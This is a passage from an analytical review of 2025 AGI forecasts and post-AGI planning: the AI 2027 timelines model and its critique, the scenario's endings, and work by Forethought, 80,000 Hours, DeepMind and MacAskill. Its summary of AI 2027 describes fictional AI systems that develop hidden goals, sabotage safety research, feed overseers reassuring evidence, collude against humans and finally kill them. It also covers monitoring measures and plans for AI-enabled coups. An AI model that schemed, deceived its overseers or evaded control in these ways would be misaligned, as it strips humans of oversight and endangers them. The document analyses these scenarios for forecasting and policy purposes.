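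The choice of curve moves Lifland's date three years earlier. It also makes the target horizon matter much less, since the forecasters' dates are eight months apart even though one of them requires a horizon 80 times as long.

The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI in-house than they sell. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from their ranges. Jurkovic's median was in 2027, and Lifland's was in August of that year. Lifland's median is earlier than either of his dates in the table, and the assumed speed-up of research probably explains much of the difference.

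Lifland put more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, and the median human given eight hours scored 0.66. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach 1.5, roughly what the best human could manage in eight hours. A curve fitted to past scores suggested 2026. They then listed the gaps between a high score on RE-Bench and the real job, and guessed how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

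| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

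The professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, were the only contributors from outside the project's circle. Their estimates of the gaps add up to about 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. The three forecasts differed most over work that can't be checked automatically, which was already a question about reasoning models. Lifland's range for that gap ran from less than a month to almost four years. He wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

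The last step again shortens the total because AI speeds up research as it improves. Lifland assumed that by the time a superhuman coder arrived, algorithms would be improving 8.5 times as fast as without AI, while Jurkovic assumed 5.5 times as fast.

These are the medians, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
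| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Time horizons, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | | |
| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | | |

The three overall judgements allow for factors the models leave out, such as politics and the wider economy, and all give later dates than the models do. The ranges are so wide that they include both a superhuman coder in 2026 and none by 2050. The forecast also assumes that no government or company deliberately slows progress and that no war or pandemic disrupts it.

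### The story up to the vote

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster with the help of its AI. By the end of that year, the stock market has risen 30%, junior programmers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people have marched against AI in Washington. In February 2027, China steals the company's best model. A month later, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI coder and runs 200,000 copies of it.

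In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheap version to the public. Companies almost stop hiring programmers. One in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend, and 60% disapprove of OpenBrain. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on beating China.

By September, the company's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check honesty only in narrow areas, so it develops goals of its own. It plans to build a successor that serves those goals, and it secretly sabotages research that might expose it. OpenBrain's safety team finds strong but circumstantial evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. The government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide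 whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

The story splits into two versions at a committee vote of 6–4. In one version the majority wants to carry on, and in the other it wants to slow down. Ten people who hold their seats by appointment or office make the most important decision in the story, and nobody else has a vote. Public anger is one of the reasons the committee agrees to slow down in the second version.

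### The race ending

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice, lobbying well and trading favours, without needing to hypnotise anyone, and it makes sure that the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By December 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals are talking to it for hours a day. The AI Futures Project says this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

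Ordinary people notice very little of this, because life gets better. In 2028 many of them lose their jobs, but AI systems in government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians become unusually generous. Some displaced workers earn enormous salaries building factories in special economic zones, where an AI gives them detailed instructions through their phones and glasses.

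In 2028, the American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to support each other against the humans. The following year, both countries replace them with a joint successor as part of a peace deal. The successor is supposed to serve everyone, but it inherits the aims of the two systems that designed it.

In AI 2027, humans are obsolete by late 2029. A few industries still sell things to the robot economy. Everyone else either lives on a very luxurious basic income or, like the leaders who are "still leading", pretends to do a job. Institutions remain, but AI has captured them so thoroughly that most people wouldn't resist even if it turned against humans. The main text doesn't mention the 2028 presidential election, and the result seems unlikely to have made a difference.

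In the scenario, the joint successor AI needs the land people live on, so in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors.

Until its last few months, this society looks much like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Nobody needs human labour, people live on income they can't defend, and governments no longer answer to them. But Kulveit and colleagues wanted to show that humans could lose their influence without any AI plotting against them, whereas in the race ending AI systems bring this situation about on purpose and wait to strike until they're sure of winning. The race ending is therefore a takeover story, and anyone who accepted its account of the danger would work on detecting AI systems like Agent-4 and giving them better goals. Economic policy would not stop Agent-5, because Agent-5 already runs the economy extremely well.

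### The slowdown ending

Here the committee cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, researchers catch them contradicting each other, and OpenBrain shuts the system down. The company brings in outside experts and builds a less capable AI that has to reason in plain English, so people can read its plans. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, OpenBrain has an AI whose goals actually match those in its written rules, and its successors are superintelligent by April.

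The authors think this ending is technically optimistic. They warn that they don't recommend it and that it is only their best guess at how humanity could muddle through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

Once AI does what people tell it to, it matters who gives the instructions. To protect America's lead, the President uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which ends up with half the world's supply. In return, the five companies' chief executives get a share of the control through an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules.

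Some members of the Oversight Committee fantasise about taking over the world, and AI 2027 describes two ways they could do it. An insider could train the AI to be secretly loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to its successors, or a president could openly claim command of the military's AI as commander-in-chief. A ruler with an obedient robot army wouldn't need the willing soldiers and officials that older coups depended on. Nobody attempts a takeover in the story, partly because the plotters fear their allies would betray them and partly because all members can read one another's conversations with the AI.

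In the scenario, the 2028 presidential election is mostly fair. The committee could have decided the result by giving one side a superhuman campaign adviser, but it offers both parties the same access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might go to the press if it didn't. Voters therefore get a real choice of president only because a body they didn't elect allows it. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job, so they differ little on employment. When someone asks the Vice President at a public meeting who controls the AI, he refers vaguely to a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress in charge. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily.

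AI 2027 describes a 2029 in which some people have makeshift government jobs and others live on a generous basic income. Poverty disappears, even in developing countries, but inequality soars, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the "tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". Nearly all government revenue comes from the AI companies, which AI 2027 compares to a poor country's reliance on huge oil fields. A superintelligent surveillance system mostly just fights crime. People turn to shopping, religion or communes, and the government largely doesn't interfere. Around 2030, AI systems organise a bloodless coup in China, and countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

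The last part of the ending is about who rules the future. AI 2027 argues that the committee can't hold all the real power forever while democracy carries on around it, because the public would eventually notice and demand that power back. Members who believe in democracy might then expose the others, and control could extend to Congress and eventually to the public. But the committee could also keep its power. Some members are ambitious, some fear what investigators would find if they lost their protection, and all of them have an adviser that could show them how to succeed at almost no risk. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible and says the struggle would most likely be over by 2028, before outsiders knew it had taken place.

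Rodriguez and Cox (2026) sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That is too bleak for the slowdown ending, since AI 2027 leaves the question open, but it does identify the danger that a small group of humans will have unlimited means after alignment is solved. Structural pressure also plays a part. Competition with China drives nearly every bad decision in both endings, and the oil comparison, which gets only a sentence, is close to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that a state which lives on AI profits has little reason to look after its citizens.

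The two endings describe almost the same economy. The sentence about people being happy to be replaced appears in both, with only the name of the AI changed. In each, a superintelligent civil service manages mass unemployment and people receive money. That may be a reasonable thing to expect of superintelligence, but it leaves the best-known scenario of 2025 with little to offer anyone who wanted to know how a basic income would work, who would pay for it in the years before AI ran the government, or how citizens could hold on to it. The scenario is also poor evidence that very short timelines shifted attention towards gradual, structural harms. AI 2027 predicted AGI sooner than nearly anyone else did, and its main concern was takeover, followed by coups.

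### Is the model evidence, or an illustration?

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examined only the timelines model, covering both the code and the write-up, and objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that period is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The starting horizon does not affect that date. When a Reddit user set it to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

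The forecasters had given this curve a 40 to 45% chance, and titotal found little to justify it. The recent speed-up in METR's data might be a blip, or a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued for the curve by noting that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this counts against it. Progress looks faster than it is, because the older models had been finished for longer when they appeared on the graph. titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched it about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

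Oddly, the simulation for the second method, "benchmarks and gaps", never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters entered their own dates instead, which differed noticeably from the curve's. The graph that the group had shared on social media as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They admitted that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew the argument about release dates, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. But they defended their approach. They said there isn't enough data to settle how AI progress will go, so forecasters have to rely partly on judgement, and a model that does this openly is better than none. They challenged others to produce a better one. Even with no built-in acceleration, they got a more than 10% chance of superhuman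 coders by the end of 2027.

The largest correction came in May, before the critique, when Lifland followed suggestions from a reader called Peter Johnson and changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research, along with several smaller things. These changes moved his median 18 months later on the first method and 15 months later on the second. In July the AI Futures Project noted in the scenario that updates had moved the median a year and a half later. It reported in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the main correction prompted by titotal would have added about nine months to the April result.

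This last error was a coding mistake that made AI speed up research too early. Suppose AI currently makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. At the halfway point between current AI and a superhuman coder, the forecasters intended progress to be 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

The exchange was about what kind of evidence the model was supposed to provide. One commenter complained that its details looked like free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions. Another thought this was fine because the model's purpose was to check that a worldview formed on other grounds didn't contradict known trends. Lifland partly agreed with the complaint, saying he had tried not to choose inputs that suited his existing beliefs but probably had done so to some extent. He also pointed out that the modelling had changed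 both his and Kokotajlo's minds, which it wouldn't have done if it only illustrated what they already believed.

On the technical points titotal was mostly right, and *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that disputed titotal's wider conclusions, called the investigation phenomenal. The 2027 date follows from assumptions that some well-informed people find reasonable, but the model can't establish that 2027 is more likely than 2032. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same model with different assumptions and got 2032. Readers who saw simulations and confidence intervals could easily have mistaken the date for a measurement. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but this would have been more useful when the scenario came out in April.

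titotal's final objection was to people "basing life decisions" on models like this one. That doesn't quite follow from the rest. Somebody who thinks that nobody can tell whether AGI will arrive in 3 years or 30 still has to decide what to do, and might sensibly prepare for the early date as well.

### The year in the title

Critics also objected that the title named 2027 although every author's median forecast was later. In a note added in November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year for AGI at the time of publication and that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Lifland's was 2030 for a superhuman coder and later for AGI.

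The authors had disclosed this. The supplement gave the medians in its first table, and the scenario described 2027 only as one of the most likely years. A story needs a date, and the most likely year is a fair choice, but far more people see a title than open a supplement. Even "most likely" was less certain than it sounds, because the forecast from Lifland's first method peaked in 2026. After the May revision, his two models gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. That is high enough to take seriously, but it also means that, by the authors' own estimates, the story was probably set too early.

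Anyone who started planning in 2025 because "the experts say 2027" was reacting to an earlier date than the experts had in mind, which also matters when judging whether shortened timelines led to the turn to planning.

### Who read it

By the group's own count, quoted by titotal, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. By June, a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, said that nobody has a crystal ball but recommended reading the scenario as a way to notice important questions.

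The scenario's most prominent known reader is Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox write that millions read it, but not everyone who visits a long website reads it. It is safer to say that around a million people opened it in the first weeks and that several million have at least heard the story. None of this shows that Vance or anyone else changed a policy because of it. But very few works about life after AGI had ever reached an audience this large, and this one had a year in its title. If forecasts did prompt people to plan, AI 2027 is one of the forecasts most likely to have reached them.

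### How the first year turned out

*AI 2027* included many numerical predictions so that people could check it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared these with events. It scored each measure by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in what they called a preliminary analysis of newer data.

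Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, barely up from 72% at the start. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than June. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the authors had since concluded that they overestimated the speedup in early 2025. By their revised estimate, the speedup at the end of the year had only reached the level at which the scenario began.

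METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model in which events move as fast as in the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that the group had shared online. The measure that titotal's critique was mostly about was therefore almost exactly on schedule, while people who judged by the widely shared graph would have concluded that progress was far behind. One year of on-schedule growth doesn't show that the accelerating curve is right, because the competing curves barely differ over so short a period.

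Most of the descriptive predictions held up. "AI 2027" had predicted that AI agents for everyday errands would be impressive but unreliable and not widely used, while coding agents would start to change programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both to be about right. They were assessing their own predictions, but they published their calculations, and the main result was unfavorable to them. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave 75% or 84%, and they chose to lead with a lower figure.

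In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between roughly August 2027 and November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer than this arithmetic suggests, because computing power and research staff can't keep growing so quickly, and they moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These grades cover only AI and the AI business in 2025, which the authors had always considered the easy part to predict, and don't test the story's committee, basic income or fair election.

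## March to October 2025: organisations begin to plan for the period after AGI

In the spring of 2025 a few organisations began to include the years after AGI in their work. The research non-profit Forethought published a long paper on the subject on 11 March. Around 20 March the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it was reorganising itself around AGI, and in April Google DeepMind advertised for a scientist to study what comes after it. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both acted before AI 2027, the year's best-known forecast, came out on 3 April, so it can't have prompted them.

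### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks readers to imagine that the discoveries, wars and crises of the century after 1925 had happened within ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This faster pace is dangerous because people still think at the same speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

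The paper's central claim is that AI would probably cause a speed-up of this size once it could replace human researchers. The claim is based on the growth of "AI research effort", roughly the number of human researchers it would take to do the AI's work.

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power available for running AI | 2.5-fold |
| AI work done per unit of computing power | 10-fold |
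| AI research effort (the two multiplied) | 25-fold |
| Human research effort | 4% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing about 600 times as fast as human effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in almost 18 years, so the ratio of doubling times is only about 80, but this supports the same argument. While AI does a small fraction of the world's research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI does as much as all human researchers together, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

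Ten times as much progress takes far more than ten times the effort, because researchers use up the easy discoveries and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, effort has to rise about 600-fold over the decade. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which makes 10,000. In their conservative scenario, training runs can't get any bigger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over ten years that comes to 5¹⁰, or about ten million, which is a thousand times more than they need. (One passage gives the low figure as ten billion, but the numbers in their table multiply out to ten million.)

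The multiplication by ten is the weak point, since nobody knows how much the need for experiments would hold AI back. They answer partly that progress is an average across fields, so enough of it in mathematics, computer science and simulated biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress. That supports the headline claim, but several of the dangers they go on to describe, such as drone swarms, depend on things that have to be built. They also expect AI to design far better experiments and robots eventually to run them, which is a more convincing answer, though it probably implies a slower start.

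### The challenges besides alignment

Many people who expect superintelligence think that everything depends on alignment. If AI is misaligned, humanity loses control for good, and if it isn't, AI solves our other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper against this "all or nothing" view. They list many other "grand challenges", including these:

| Challenge | One of their examples |
|---|---|
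| Destructive technology | Enough insect-sized killer drones for everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar |
| Concentration of power | A leading AI company quickly builds an automated army of its own |
| Lock-in of values | AI enforces a treaty forever, even if both sides come to regret it |
| Digital minds | "One AI instance, one vote" would hand power to whichever AI copied itself fastest |
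| Space | One country takes the Solar System's resources first and dominates the rest without a war |
| Competitive pressure | The countries least careful about safety grow fastest |
| Persuasion | People grow so wary of AI arguments that they ignore the correct ones |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth ends up in a few hands |

The paper lists AI takeover first and describes it as neglected, but leaves the details to other writers. It covers gradual disempowerment in one short passage on competitive pressure, citing Kulveit and colleagues, and gives much more space to seizures of power by humans. The paper therefore widened the range of dangers considered without putting the structural ones at the top, and some of its most prominent cases still involve deliberate plots.

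### Why AI can't do all of it later

One argument for waiting is that nothing else on the list will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and that if it's aligned, it will handle the list better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

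But some problems would arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence wouldn't restore the old government, because the group would control the superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than AI takeover, since an AI-driven coup is easier with help from people who already have some power.

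The chance to deal with other problems comes before they arise. Governments are already setting rules on autonomous weapons, and in March 2025 a major new agreement on outer space looked likely by about 2027. The last significant one was then nearly 60 years old. Treaties take years to negotiate however good the advice is, and the politicians in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected years earlier.

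MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a bargain between the United States and China. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it, provided that each additional share matters less than the one before. So while neither country knows who will reach superintelligence first, both could gain by promising to share if they win. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make such a promise and may have no reason to keep an earlier one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible would be very hard. They suggest that AI could help, which brings back some of the reliance on later AI that they were arguing against.

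They also propose steps to take now. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI models. AI companies could decide in advance what a model should do if a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Everyone could agree on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning research. Another proposal is to improve AI algorithms faster today, so that less room for improvement remains later and the fastest period is less extreme. People who mainly fear a takeover in the next few years would probably object to this last proposal.

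According to a post announcing it on the forum LessWrong, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* set the "high-level agenda" for what Forethought was likely to focus on. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing partly because they see a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. But they call an intelligence explosion only "more likely than not" this century, and they compare preparation to home insurance, which you have to buy before you see smoke.

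Their argument depends more on the speed of the intelligence explosion than on its date. A fast explosion in 2050 would raise nearly all the same problems, and a space treaty signed in 2027 might still be in force. A near date makes the problems more urgent, because people now in office would have to answer questions that sound like science fiction, such as who owns the asteroids.

### 80,000 Hours changes its strategy

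80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It had advised readers on problems ranging from factory farming to nuclear war, but in March 2025 it decided to put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the charity 80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no" research into careers in areas unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. Pandemics and nuclear war still counted as part of its focus where AI made them more dangerous. It kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs outside AI, though with a higher bar for inclusion. It also planned to expand its headhunting and its capacity to produce content. Later in the year, 80,000 Hours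 (2025) reviewed its work since 2023 and listed the AGI focus among its main changes, alongside several new programmes, including a restarted headhunting service and a video programme.

The charity's first reason was that it thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It added that there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and that it was well placed to help people use that time. This is the clearest case from that spring of an organisation changing its work because AGI seemed near.

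The forecasts of early 2025 can't be the whole cause of 80,000 Hours' shift towards AGI, because the charity had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, wrote in the comments on *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity had been talking about this for more than a year, so the discussion began before OpenAI released its reasoning models. Much of the new work was about making AI safe rather than planning for the society that follows, but Arden Koehler, who ran the charity's website, wanted it to cover more than "catastrophic misalignment", including AI's effects on other problems.

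The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement as a whole, had access to the same forecasts but kept its broad approach. Its chief of staff, Oscar Howie, replied in the thread that the Centre agreed AI risk was critically important but still saw the movement as bigger than any one cause. Short timelines alone were evidently not enough to make an organisation reorganise. It probably also mattered that 80,000 Hours already put AI first and saw its job as telling readers which problems were most pressing.

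### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the date as "by 2030". The page on the 80,000 Hours website also had "by 2030" until January 2026, when the charity changed it to "within the next decade". According to a footnote on the page, 80,000 Hours still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gives neither period a probability above 50%.

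The charity moved its forecast for AGI later but kept its strategy. If the decision had depended on AGI arriving by 2030, the charity should at least have reconsidered it after changing the forecast. More likely, any substantial chance of AGI within about ten years would have been enough for it to make the same decision. The edited page also gives readers who miss the footnote the impression that the 2025 decision was based on the looser date from the start.

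Critics had raised this possibility at the time. One forum user asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a set amount, or if models failed a set test by 2030. The user left the figures blank for the charity to fill in. In its announcement, the charity had already promised to look for signs that the plan was going wrong, but it named none and warned that the threshold for changing course would be "reasonably high". Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI levelled off. Koehler did not commit to changing back, but acknowledged that its reputation might well suffer and said that slow progress would probably be worse for the charity's impact "but better for the world".

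Other objections had less to do with dates. A user called Rockwell wanted a separate organisation for AGI so that the existing one could survive. If AGI was five years away, Rockwell argued, the world also needed its experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a student group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought that if the charity had strong views about where its advice led, it was "far better to be honest about this" than to appear neutral.

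Some critics thought the charity was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal. That's true, but the critics were disputing the choice of goal.

### Google DeepMind's post-AGI researcher

In April, Google DeepMind advertised a London-based job, *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, to study "what comes after Artificial General Intelligence". The researcher would lead projects on how AGI might affect areas such as economics, law, health and wellbeing, education and machine consciousness. They would also study the path from AGI to superintelligence, map potential outcomes, and build ways of measuring AI's effects on society. Applicants needed experience with large language models and a PhD, which could be in a technical subject or in philosophy, sociology, political science or economics.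 Applications closed on 25 April.

Google DeepMind gave no date for AGI in the advertisement and didn't explain why it was hiring then. It came closest to giving a reason in a safety report published earlier that month, where it wrote that AI able to match or beat people at most mental work "could be here within the coming years". 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* quoted that line but was sceptical. The news site argued that no leading company had shown it was close to AGI, and that talk of AGI's huge effects is useful marketing. It allowed that Google DeepMind might be taking concrete steps, or might only be signalling that it believed AGI was possible.

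A single vacancy couldn't show whether Google DeepMind expected AGI or only wanted to look as if it did, but the later ones make mere signalling less likely, since the company could have done that for less money. It advertised the job again that autumn, without machine consciousness among the key questions, and in December it was looking for someone to help find a path to "positive" AGI futures. By March 2026 the post belonged to a team that Google DeepMind described as "uniquely mandated to map the post-AGI future", and the work had become more technical and included forecasts of AI progress and tests for superhuman systems. The company also advertised separately for a social scientist to study the political, economic, social and cultural effects of AGI and for a communications lead for the research.

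### How company leaders pictured life after AGI

The heads of the AI companies also wrote about this period, usually more cheerfully. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, Sam Altman said the takeoff had already begun but expected it to feel manageable to people living through it. He thought AI would probably start to produce original insights in 2026, and that robots might do useful work in the physical world in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies that had never been realistic.

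Altman's plan was to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country had too much of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse had warned against a similar order three months earlier. If a small group can seize power with AI that falls short of superintelligence, sharing superintelligence afterwards comes too late. Altman wanted society to start discussing the limits on AI as soon as possible, but he didn't say who should set them or how.

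In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He was less sure about work. He thought people would keep jobs for a while through comparative advantage, because even when AI is better at everything, it pays to have humans do the tasks where AI's lead is smallest. Eventually, he thought, AI would become so capable and cheap that this would stop working, and the present economic system would no longer make sense.

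He left open what might replace it, but thought a large basic income might be part of the answer. He also imagined an economy of AI systems that would pass resources on to humans according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. The second idea is close to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Altman and Amodei used their essays to state what they expected and hoped for, and neither essay included a budget or a research programme.

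### MacAskill's proposal for effective altruism

On 10 October, MacAskill (2025) called in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* for the effective altruism movement to take on "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well", while continuing its older work. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, was trying to turn Forethought's argument into a programme for all of it. Some people were instead treating effective altruism as finished now that AI safety had become a field of its own, and others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare.

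The movement's usual list had five entries: global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and work on the movement itself. He added eleven:

- the character that AI systems should have
- the welfare of AI systems
- their economic and political rights
- AI-driven persuasion and damage to public reasoning
- AI tools for better reasoning and coordination
- coups by humans using AI
- the preservation of democracy
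- gradual disempowerment
- the governance of space
- risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- research into overall strategy

MacAskill suggested that areas outside the traditional causes should take up 30% or more of the movement's teaching material. About half of its online public debate could be about the transition to a post-AGI society. Perhaps 15% of its people would work mainly in the new areas, rising to 30% or more, and at least half would keep in mind a possible move into them. These were rough targets that he had no power to impose. He thought the areas were neglected partly because AI safety had become so attractive, with some employers offering starting pay of about $1 million a year, including shares.

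His reason was fast AI progress, and he expected enormous change within ten years. But he accepted that the work on his list would achieve less if AGI was three years away, and more if it came later and takeoff was slower. He gave the example of a 20-year-old student who needs three years of preparation before contributing to AI safety. That student could start in 2028 at the earliest, which may be too late to prevent a takeover if AGI comes very soon, whereas work on rights or institutions would still matter afterwards. The case for planning beyond takeover was therefore strongest if AGI was close but still left time to prepare.

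### Objections to the October essay

In the discussion of the essay, Toby Ord, another philosopher in the movement, argued that other problems deserve effort even if AI takeover is very likely. He assumed a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that humanity wastes most of the future anyway. The chance of a good outcome is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10%. Halving both raises it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%, and is probably easier.

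The result depends on the estimated size of each problem. MacAskill considered someone who sees a 90% risk of takeover but expects other problems to remove only half the value of a future without one. Eliminating the takeover risk would then raise the expected value from 5% to 50% of the best possible, while halving both problems would raise it to only 41%. He still favoured a mixture of work on both, because halving two risks is likely to be easier than eliminating one.

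Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, doubted that anyone could solve some of these problems in time without a decades-long pause in AI development. Protecting people from AI persuasion, for example, might require progress in philosophy that normally takes generations. Dai feared that a movement built around the new causes would become attached to its own solutions and make a pause harder to achieve.

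MacAskill replied that he favoured slowing down, but that most of the benefit would come from the early part of the slowdown. If the value of time grows with its logarithm, then stretching the intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and is far easier. Dai countered that this changes when several problems must all be solved. In Dai's illustrative formula, each problem starts with a 50% chance of being solved, and every ten years of pause (if the units are years) halves the chance of failure.

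| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four of four problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first when there is one problem, but when there are four it adds slightly more. The formula is invented, and it assumes that the problems are independent and that failing at one ruins everything. Still, it shows that MacAskill's reply works only if partial success is worth a lot.

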